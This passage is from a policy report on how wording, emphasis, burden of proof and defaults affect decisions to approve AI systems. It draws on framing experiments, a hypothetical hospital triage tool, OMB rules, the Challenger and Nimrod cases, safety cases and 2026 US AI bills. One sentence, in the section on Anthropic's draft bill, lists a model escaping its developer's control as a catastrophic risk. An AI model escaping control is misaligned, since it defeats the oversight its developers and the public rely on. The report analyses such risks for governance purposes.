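Septiari and Goedono (2019), in *Does Attribute Framing Exist in Audit Decision Aid?*, gave 56 Indonesian accounting students the accounts of an invented company and asked them to estimate how much of the money owed to the company would never be paid. The students then saw a software tool's estimate of 750,000 rupiah and could revise their own estimates. Half read that the tool was correct in 8 out of 10 cases, and half read that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10.

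The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the tool's figure, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete agreement). The mean was 0.33 with the positive wording and 0.18 with the negative (p = 0.03). At those averages, a student who first estimated 700,000 would have added about 16,500 after the positive wording and 9,000 after the negative. The standardised effect is about 0.6, twice as large as Domin and Klawitter's, but with 28 students in each group the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2.

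*Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids* (2020), by the same two researchers, found the effect again with 65 students and 13 accounting trainees. Participants relied more on the tool after reading the positive wording, unless they had also read a warning message. This is weak confirmation because the 78 participants were split across six conditions, with about 13 in each.

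Kim and Song (2020) studied how message framing and timing affect people's acceptance of an AI's suggestions, and included a group that received no information about the system's performance. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, people were more likely to accept suggestions from a system described as 80% accurate than from one described as having a 20% error rate, but acceptance was highest in the group that received no performance information.

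A likely explanation is that people expect automated systems to be nearly perfect, so 80% disappoints them in either wording. If reviewers react the same way, a vendor who leaves out its results may gain more than one who words them favourably. Many of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study gave no performance results on their forms, and they would then benefit. Leaving out results would not work on a reviewer who, like Rebecca, must reject a system when the vendor won't provide the information.

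Sánchez Olszewski ran a much larger experiment, in which 750 people played recruiters and decided whether to interview a series of candidates. An AI tool presented each candidate's prospects as a probability of success (such as 80%), a probability of failure (such as 20%), or a table showing both. The wording described the candidate's prospects rather than the tool's accuracy. The choice of wording made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the tool, either in the whole sample (p = 0.31) or among the 360 who passed both attention checks (p = 0.60).

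Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the candidates' grades, work experience and test scores drew attention away from the wording. In experiments that found strong effects, participants often had little other information. A review group with a long file on a system may therefore be less influenced by wording than one that reads only a summary slide. Culture could also matter. In an earlier experiment by Huerta and colleagues, which Sánchez Olszewski describes, the framing of an automated system's report affected Mexican participants' willingness to investigate fraud but not Americans'.

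These studies may disagree partly because participants gave different types of answer. The accounting students could move slightly towards the tool's estimate, and Domin and Klawitter's managers could lower their rating by a point. In the studies with no significant effect, participants had to pick one of three systems or say yes or no to a candidate. Duchon and colleagues' earlier framing experiment, in which supervisors could adjust the size of a team's budget, fits this pattern. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but they give a reason not to treat a change in trust or stated willingness as a change in decisions.

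People also respond to real differences in performance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors and then bid for the chance to use it in a paid task. The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not deter people more than errors on hard ones. A reviewer who cares about performance should be less willing to use a tool that makes more errors, so the drop in bids is not a framing effect.

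*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on national security decisions in which some participants read that an AI system had completed "extensive testing and training". This description made participants with above-average trust in AI substantially more likely to change their answers to match the system's. Participants who had done best in the practice rounds changed their answers about 20% of the time for the well-tested system and 16% for the other. Participants had good reason to treat the systems differently, because testing is a real difference between them.

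### Larger samples and professional reviewers

Few of these participants review AI systems for a living. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a more relevant group, 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each manager watched one of three videos, about AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to replace workers, or an unrelated topic. The video about job losses reduced their intention to adopt AI and recommend it to others by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This effect was larger than in either 2025 experiment on describing a system, but the video presented evidence that some managers may not have known, so the experiment tested emphasis and information rather than equivalent wording.

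Other experiments are designed for professionals. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, planned for January 2026, gives HR and finance managers identical drafts with deliberate errors and changes only how it describes the AI assistant. It measures, among other things, how many errors the managers catch and how confident they are in signing off the work. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026) varies the framing of AI for officials who deal directly with citizens. *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets out imaginary cases for physicians that vary the clinical risk, the AI's result and how much the physician knows about the system. These designs deal mainly with how professionals use or check AI, and much less with whether an organisation should approve it.

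An experiment on approval would need a large sample. By the usual standard, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the standardised effect. An effect of 0.3 requires about 175 people per group, 0.2 about 390, and 0.1 about 1,570. Septiari and Goedono's first experiment, with 28 per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or more. When so small a study does find a significant effect, it will often have overestimated it.

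Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment was large enough to detect an odds ratio of about 0.62, but would have needed around 2,400 people to detect the ratio of 0.81 that it estimated. An experiment on yes-or-no decisions would need a similarly large sample, about 1,570 people in each group, to detect a fall in approvals from 50% to 45%. Such a fall could still matter in practice, since an organisation that reviewed 100 borderline systems would approve about five fewer of them.

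Researchers could use fewer people if each reviewer judged several invented systems, some described by accuracy and some by error rate. But a reviewer who sees both wordings may notice that they are equivalent and try to be consistent, which would hide the effect. Merritt and colleagues have shown that it is possible to recruit 2,000 managers. An experiment that split that many people into two groups could detect a difference of about six percentage points in approval rates.

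## Safety wording and efficiency wording

Someone proposing an AI system can stress that it is safer or that it is faster. These are different claims, so reviewers may have good reason to respond to them differently. But this choice, called emphasis framing, can change a decision even when reviewers have all the relevant facts, because it can affect which result they treat as decisive, what they compare the system with and which experts they ask.

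### One triage tool, two proposals

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It runs a trial with 10,000 patients, of whom 200 need immediate treatment. Nurses rate each patient alone, then see the tool's rating and make a final decision. The hospital compares waiting times with those in earlier weeks, before it had the tool. (All the figures are invented.)

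| Result | Nurses alone | Nurses with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 170 | 172 |
| Emergencies missed | 30 | 28 |
| Average wait for other patients | 90 minutes | 70 minutes |

The tool helps the nurses recognise 12 emergencies that they had missed, but leads them to miss 10 that they had recognised.

A senior doctor proposes the tool as a way to cut missed emergencies. The relevant figure is now the fall from 30 misses to 28, which could easily be due to chance. If the tool really prevents two misses for every 200 emergencies, the hospital would need about 8,600 emergencies, or about 430,000 patients, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Reviewers would also ask what happened to patients after they went home, since some emergencies become obvious only later, and would ask emergency physicians to examine the 10 counterfactual misses. They might well withhold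 the tool for lack of proof.

An operations manager proposes the same tool as a way to cut waiting times. The trial now has to detect a 20-minute reduction. If individual waits have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the standardised effect is one-third, and the formula 15.7 / d² gives about 140 patients per group. In practice the hospital would need more, because everyone waits longer on a busy day, but a trial could still answer the question in weeks. Reviewers would check whether the trial weeks were unusually quiet, and whether patients left sooner or just joined the queue for a scan earlier. They would consult managers and schedulers, who might point out that another nurse would cut waits just as much.

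Each proposal leaves out a safety consideration. The trial results are compatible with anything from about seven more missed emergencies per 10,000 patients to 11 fewer, and a group that looks only at waiting times may never notice the possible increase. If it looks only at missed emergencies, it may not notice that shorter queues also improve safety, because the 28 patients whom the nurses still wrongly rate as less urgent would see a doctor sooner too.

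The emphasis may change how the tool behaves. Staff have to set the cut-off above which it rates a patient as urgent. A low cut-off catches more emergencies but sends more people to the front of the queue, so a hospital that bought the tool for safety would probably choose a lower cut-off than one that bought it for speed.

A third sponsor might argue that a neighbouring hospital already uses the tool. This competition argument uses a rival as the benchmark instead of the hospital's own nurses. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar comparison when they cited what other developers might release. The neighbour's choice is useful evidence if the neighbour tested the tool carefully, but very weak evidence if it bought the tool because a third hospital had one.

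In a Veterans Affairs hospital, the first two proposals would face the same federal review, because OMB presumes that AI used for patient risk assessment is high-impact, whatever its sponsor's aim. The staff would still choose which benefit to measure. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the earlier version of OMB's rules, listed costs, waiting times and risk to human life as examples of what an agency could aim to reduce, without ranking them.

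### Experiments with consumers and managers

The closest experiments on this kind of emphasis come from consumer research. *Not my responsibility* (Puntiroli, Pino and colleagues, 2025) used two descriptions of products that run themselves. The "autonomy" description stressed convenience and how little the user had to do, while the "energy efficiency" description stressed low consumption. Participants then chose between faster or more powerful versions of the product and versions that used less energy.

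In the first study, 367 people recruited online imagined buying an electric car and chose among seven versions, from 90 to 181 horsepower. On a scale where 7 was the least powerful version, the mean choice was 2.91 after the autonomy description and 3.95 after the energy description, a difference of about 0.68 standard deviations. A third group, who read about a car with manual controls, averaged 3.43, so the autonomy description shifted choices about half a point towards more power and the energy description about half a point towards less.

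The third study gave 330 people in the United Kingdom a program that solved image puzzles. Its seven versions took between 3 and 21 seconds, and participants had to wait for the version they chose. The energy description again led to greener choices, with means of 3.30 and 2.66, a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations.

In both studies, the descriptions made different factual claims. For example, participants read that the car was "one of the most functional" or "one of the most sustainable" on the market. The second study is a better test of emphasis alone. Its 283 American participants read about a cooking machine, and both descriptions said it had adjustable blade speed, which saves time, and adjustable temperature, which saves electricity. The researchers varied the order of these features, which benefit was presented as the main one, and whether the machine was labelled "functional"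 or "eco-friendly". They also entered participants in a lottery for the machine's value, about €250, to encourage honest choices.

When the machine was a robot that worked by itself, the share of people choosing the greener version was about 30 percentage points higher after the energy description (95% interval 15 to 45). When it was an ordinary tool that the user controlled, the published differences imply a gap of only about two points. The effect of emphasis may therefore depend heavily on the product. (The paper also reports that the descriptions explained 70% of the variation in choices in the first study and 55% in the second. These look like misprints, since its test statistics imply about 7% and 5.5%.)

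Puntiroli and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about while choosing. In the third study, concern for the environment and future generations averaged 4.50 out of 7 after the energy description and 3.31 after the autonomy description. Participants' sense of responsibility for the program's energy use hardly differed. The difference in concern fits the idea that emphasis changes which criterion people apply, but participants answered after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

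All the participants were consumers choosing for themselves, and none could turn the product down. "Efficiency" also had a different meaning in the studies than it has in a hospital memo. A promise to save staff time is closer to the autonomy description, which led people to favour speed and power. Such a promise might also lead reviewers to prefer a faster setting, but the studies do not show whether it would lead them to deploy a system they would otherwise have withheld.

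Merritt and colleagues' experiment had more relevant participants, 2,000 managers, but its videos were about productivity and job losses, and each manager answered alone. None of these experiments tested a real review body or compared safety, efficiency and competition arguments for the same AI system. The claim that safety wording makes a hospital board more cautious is therefore inferred from how shoppers and individual managers respond to other kinds of emphasis.

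### What local officials supported in 2020

Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 local officials in the United States in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The officials' opinions of AI depended on what it was for. The survey did not vary the wording, so these are differences between uses of AI rather than framing effects.

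Among the local officials surveyed, net support for using AI (the share in favour minus the share against) was +45% for planning for natural disasters and +18% for responding to emergency calls. It was −25% for selecting and promoting local officials like themselves, and −32% for decisions about prison sentences. For military uses, it was +38% for monitoring targets and −12% for the use of force.

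When Horowitz and Kahn asked officials for their reasons, the most common themes for self-driving vehicles were safety, effects on society and technical reliability. For surgery by autonomous systems, the most common theme was human values. Officials seem to have based their criteria on the use being considered, without a vendor suggesting them.

A sponsor can exploit this by choosing which familiar use to compare a new system to. The triage tool could be described as "help with emergency calls" or "a system that decides who gets treated first". The second description makes it sound more like deciding who should receive an organ transplant, a use with negative net support in the survey. Both comparisons are fair, and it would help a review group to consider both.

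### What RobotCorp left out of its question

Asking only about safety can also narrow the choice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial of a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes software, to make development faster and cheaper.

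RobotCorp's goal was productivity. Barrett and colleagues point out that it could also have trained its engineers, outsourced work to a cheaper country or bought better tools that did not use AI. But RobotCorp asked only whether it could deploy coding agents safely, so it never compared them with the alternatives. Suppose the agent would save $5 million a year but need safety controls costing $4 million a year, while better conventional tools would save $2 million a year after costs and need no new controls. Even if the agent passed every safety test, the company would be $1 million a year worse off with it than with the tools.

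The researchers had anticipated this danger. Their method requires the decision-maker to explain why the organisation is asking this question rather than another, because an otherwise sound case can answer the wrong question. In the trial, though, the team member who handled that part identified no gaps in understanding. According to the notes on the decision itself, the decision-maker did not grasp at all what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment, although the decision depended on it. Nobody could have estimated that loss well without knowing what RobotCorp would do instead.

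The team first asked whether the whole company could use the agent. After finding problems it could not fix in Google DeepMind's published safety case for the underlying model, it limited the agent to product developers. Later it asked instead whether to keep investing in safety controls and evidence, and left the decision about deployment to a future meeting.

That last change was sensible, since much of the evidence did not yet exist. It also made approval easier, because the company could stop investing at any time and the agent's code would not yet be running in any robots. One participant worried that this might be the first of a long, perhaps infinite, series of similar decisions. Each approval would also add to the company's sunk costs and so increase the pressure to continue.

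Nobody repeated the exercise with a broader question, so it cannot show that the narrow question changed the outcome. The team also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not run them. In one, a rival has deployed the same agent without investing in further controls, and the decision-maker must describe what the rival stands to gain and lose. This test would be useful for any group under pressure to keep up with a competitor, because the group would have to examine the competition argument instead of simply hurrying.

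### From "safety-impacting" to "high-impact"

Governments also use wording to tell reviewers what to look for. In March 2024, under President Biden, the US Office of Management and Budget set minimum safeguards for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced both terms with "high-impact", as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes.

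Other language changed at the same time. The heading above the safeguards changed from one about managing risks to "Fostering public trust in federal use of AI". A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy". OMB also cited the president's aim of advancing American "global AI dominance" and told agencies to buy American AI where possible.

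"Safety-impacting" names what a system might damage, unlike "high-impact," which could equally describe a success. In the same 2025 memo, OMB told agencies to list the AI uses "most impactful" to their missions, meaning the most valuable ones.

Several duties changed, but the tone changed more. The grounds for a waiver and most of the review steps stayed the same. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, quoted the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI as covering any "legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect", and the 2025 definition of high-impact AI uses nearly the same phrase.

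| Subject | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing benefits and risks | Agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Agencies compare benefits with their existing process, and an official signs to accept the risk |
| Alternatives | If agencies cannot measure the benefit, they should show that AI suits the task better than other strategies | Agencies need only compare AI with their existing process |
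| Exempting a use presumed to be risky | Only the Chief AI Officer can do this, after a documented risk assessment | Another appropriate official can do this by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Differences in performance between demographic groups | Agencies must test for significant differences if the AI affects rights | Agencies must describe possible effects on civil rights, with no separate test |
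| Telling people about an adverse decision | Agencies must do this if the AI affects rights | The minimum safeguards do not include this |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI | Required where appropriate for all high-impact AI |

Most of these changes give agencies more freedom, but the last one extends a protection. The 2024 rules did not require an appeal process for systems that affected only safety. Merging the categories applied the requirement to those systems too.

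The Federation of American Scientists described the 2025 rules as similar in content to the earlier ones but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. One expert quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* found more overlap with the earlier rules than he had expected, and another thought agencies would find it easier to make one determination instead of two.

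The change in duties could affect the triage tool regardless of what it is called. Under the 2024 rules, reviewers would have had to decide whether a 20-minute cut in waiting times meaningfully outweighed the possibility of seven more missed emergencies. OMB also expected agencies not to use a system unless they had shown through testing that they had sufficiently reduced the risks. Under the 2025 rules, a reviewer can point out the same possibility, but an official may accept the risk and deploy the tool.

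It is hard to tell whether the new label has had any effect of its own, because the same memo also changed the duties. When agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact in 2026, officials may have found "high-impact" less alarming than "safety-impacting". But they also no longer needed the Chief AI Officer to make the decision, which would make reclassification easier whatever the label.

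## Whether reviewers must be shown that a system is safe or that it is dangerous

The 2025 federal rules let an official accept risks that an agency previously had to show it had reduced. This shifts part of the burden of proof, the rule for which side must make its case. The burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence is inconclusive, because it then determines the decision.

### One range, two answers

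Suppose the hospital's reviewers estimate that the triage tool has a 1% to 10% chance of causing serious harm in its first year, and the hospital's limit is 5%. Nobody can show whether the chance is above or below that limit. The hospital therefore deploys the tool if its rule is "deploy unless shown dangerous" and withholds it if its rule is "withhold unless shown safe".

More evidence can remove the disagreement. Both rules lead to deployment if further tests narrow the range to between 2% and 4%, and to refusal if they narrow it to between 6% and 9%. Reviewers could instead use a single best estimate, but the decision would then depend on how they calculated it. The midpoint of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, is 3.2%, which is under it.

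Results can often be inconclusive even after a lot of testing. Suppose the hospital runs the tool through 59 simulated shifts to find out whether it causes serious harm in more or less than 5% of shifts. At 95% confidence, the tool is shown to be safe only if none of the 59 shifts involves serious harm, and dangerous only if at least seven do. Any result from one to six is inconclusive. Under the rule "deploy unless shown dangerous", the hospital would therefore use a tool that caused serious harm in six shifts, about twice the permitted rate. If the rule were "withhold unless shown safe", it would reject a tool that caused serious harm in one shift, even though the observed rate of 1.7% is well within the limit.

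The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A vendor whose product will be deployed unless somebody proves it dangerous has little reason to pay for a test that might reveal a danger. Under American law, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but the Food and Drug Administration must prove that a dietary supplement is unsafe before forcing it off the market.

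Requiring the proposer to prove that a system is safe makes most sense when the proposer holds the evidence and a mistaken approval would be hard to undo, as with an open-weight model. The case is weaker for a tool that a hospital can switch off in an afternoon, especially if waiting for proof harms patients.

### The teleconference before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had blown past a seal on that flight than on any other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended waiting until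 the O-rings were at least 53°F.

The Rogers Commission's report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident reconstructs the teleconference from participants' testimony. NASA's managers attacked Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that cold was not the cause. When they asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules.

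Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Commission that the managers came back on the line and said the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that they therefore recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

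Whether the "therefore" is justified depends on who had to prove what. In an ordinary flight review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready, so inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund told the Commission, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He agreed that the roles had switched and said he had not noticed until several days later.

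No evidence available that night could have met such a standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the day of the accident, so a prediction that they would all fail would have been wrong about most of them. The engineers could show that the launch conditions were outside everything they had tested, but that is enough to stop a launch only if the people who want to launch have to prove it is safe.

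The managers remembered the evening differently. Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had little effect on his thinking. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials with the final say never heard about the argument. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The reversed burden of proof was one of several failures. We also cannot tell from a single disaster how many safe flights a stricter rule would have delayed.

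The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers followed NASA's rules, whereas many people had concluded that they broke the rules under schedule pressure and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to treat O-ring damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. NASA also expected engineers to support any technical claim with numbers, and managers routinely challenged contractors hard. By those standards Thiokol's case was weak, because it rested largely on what Boisjoly had seen when he inspected the used boosters, and the 75°F flight seemed to contradict it.

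If Vaughan is right, the burden of proof could have shifted without anyone deciding to shift it. That makes the reversal less sinister, but it matters just as much. After 24 launches, flying had become normal, and a rule that every claim needs numbers created the most difficulty for people who wanted to depart from normal practice. A nurse could face the same difficulty if, after two years of routine use, they think the triage tool has started to misjudge elderly patients.

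### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

A safety case is designed to keep the burden of proof on the proposer. The proposer starts with a claim, such as "the chance that this tool will cause serious harm is below 5%", and divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it. For the triage tool, these might be that it rarely underrates an emergency, that the patients in the trial resemble the hospital's usual patients, and that nurses will notice its worst mistakes. Each claim needs evidence. Without evidence that nurses will notice the mistakes, the argument fails, even though nobody has shown that they would miss them. British regulators adopted this approach for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have more recently taken it up for AI.

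The main objection is that people who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, found that the aircraft's design, which allowed leaking fuel to reach a very hot pipe, probably caused the fire, and that the safety case should have exposed the danger. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished.

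Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this into a general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest, and Leveson argued that asking engineers to make a case for safety encourages this tendency. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, because they will find more hazards if they look for them.

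Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and make them shorter and easier to understand. He also blamed QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice on the Nimrod safety case, for supporting it without properly reading BAE Systems' reports. A safety case with many open hazards does not meet its own standard, but it will be rejected only if a reviewer reads it and is willing to turn it down.

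Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two software safety researchers, changed the method itself. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires the author to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it, and to record how the argument deals with each one. For the claim that nurses will notice the tool's mistakes, an obvious defeater is that nurses stop checking a tool that is usually right. The flaws that the RobotCorp team found in Google DeepMind's safety case suggest that motivated readers can find defeaters too.

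Leveson's criticism is about what a safety case's author looks for, while the burden of proof determines who loses if the search is inconclusive. A hospital can require the proposer to look for failures and still withhold the tool if the results are unclear. Dropping the safety case wouldn't remove the bias, because a vendor who has to prove nothing will still prefer favourable evidence and will have less reason to collect any evidence at all. It is less certain whether searching for defeaters makes authors noticeably more honest, because the evidence on both sides is mostly individual cases and expert judgement.

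### Who would have to prove what under the 2026 proposals

Congress has not passed a law on AI safety, but several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model. They differ in where they place the burden of proof.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, so the burden of proof would be on the government. But the secretary could also issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary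 finding, so the government could act before its evidence was complete.

The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the government to show that a model is dangerous before suspending it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on a similar scale from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

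Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would have to decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He added, in comments collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

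There is a serious argument for this arrangement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, conceded that someone who cares about safety might still limit the power to shut models down, because a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the US government had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Distrust of the government is a good reason to have a judge check its orders, but a much poorer reason to tell the judge to weigh the harm from a wrongful suspension and ignore the harm from a wrongful release. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would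 address some of the other criticisms.

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one principle would let the authorities block a model that had reached a set level of capability but did not meet the safety and security standards for that level. A regulator would need to show only that the developer had missed a standard, and no longer that a catastrophe was imminent. If the law also made the developer prove that it had met the standard, the rule would amount to "withhold unless shown safe".

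Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. During the wait, nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. When the wait ends, the developer can go ahead unless the regulator extends it, so the burden of acting passes to the regulator.

| Proposal | What would allow the government to stop a model | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
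|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and justifies the order if challenged | A preliminary finding can stop the model for up to 45 days |
| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department persuades a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |
| Amodei's capability standards | The model falls short of the standards for its level of capability | Depends on whether the law makes the developer prove compliance |
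| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing further during the wait | The model waits, then goes ahead unless the regulator extends the period |

Critics doubt that Amodei's standards would bind anyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would decide whether a developer's risk report was good enough, and points out that the big companies already test their models but the tests have little force. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want to ban "superintelligence" permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A permanent ban has no burden of proof, since no evidence of safety would lift it.

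Anthropic has applied a stricter rule to itself. Mynavi News reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. But Anthropic itself will decide whether they are good enough, and it can drop the rule at any time.

### Defaults

A burden of proof also creates a default, the outcome that follows if nobody acts. Defaults can influence people even when changing them takes almost no effort. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

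Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in *When and why defaults influence decisions* and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would choose an option when it was not the default, an effect of that size would mean that about 75% would choose it when it was.

The true average is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 papers on "nudges", a broader category that includes defaults, and estimated an average effect of 0.43. Their estimate fell to 0.08 when they assumed severe publication bias. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a different correction and got 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. An effect of 0.04 would raise a share of 50% to about 52%.

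These corrections apply to nudges of every kind, so they don't show that defaults have no effect. Results also vary widely between settings. Madrian and Shea reported in 2001 that participation in one American company's pension plan rose from less than half to 86% among new employees when the company began to enrol them automatically. An average of 0.04 describes that case poorly, though 0.68 may not fit many others.

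It is uncertain how much of this applies to a review group, because the organ donors and employees in these studies were choosing for themselves and did not have to defend their choice to a committee. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three ways in which a default can work: keeping it is easier, people take it as a recommendation, and they come to regard it as something they already have. Ease probably matters less to reviewers, who have to read the file and hold a meeting whatever they decide. The implied recommendation could matter more. If a form reads "approved unless a member objects", a junior member may be right to infer that management expects approval. The sense of already having the system would probably grow stronger the longer the organisation had used it.

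### Choosing and rejecting

Even without a default, an organisation can ask reviewers either which option to accept or which to reject. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, argued that the two questions draw attention to different facts. In his best-known problem, 170 people read about two parents in a custody dispute. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked who should receive custody, 64% named Parent B, and when asked who should be denied it, 55% also named Parent B.

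The two figures add up to 119%, whereas they would add up to 100% if the question made no difference. Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons to accept when choosing and reasons to refuse when rejecting, and Parent B offers more of both. A new AI system resembles Parent B because it has striking benefits and striking faults, while the existing arrangement is familiar and unremarkable. On Shafir's account, a group would tend to pick the system both when asked what to adopt and when asked what to rule out.

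The effect has not held up well. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results like the originals, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. The overall effect was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 in the original study. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments around the world, had already tested the custody problem with more than 7,000 people. In that test the two figures added up to about 93%, a small effect in the opposite direction to Shafir's.

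Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for another idea, that people favour the more attractive option more strongly when choosing than when rejecting. If so, asking people to choose rather than reject would make little difference when two options are about equally attractive, which is when reviewers are most likely to be undecided.

### "Should we deploy?" or "should we withhold?"

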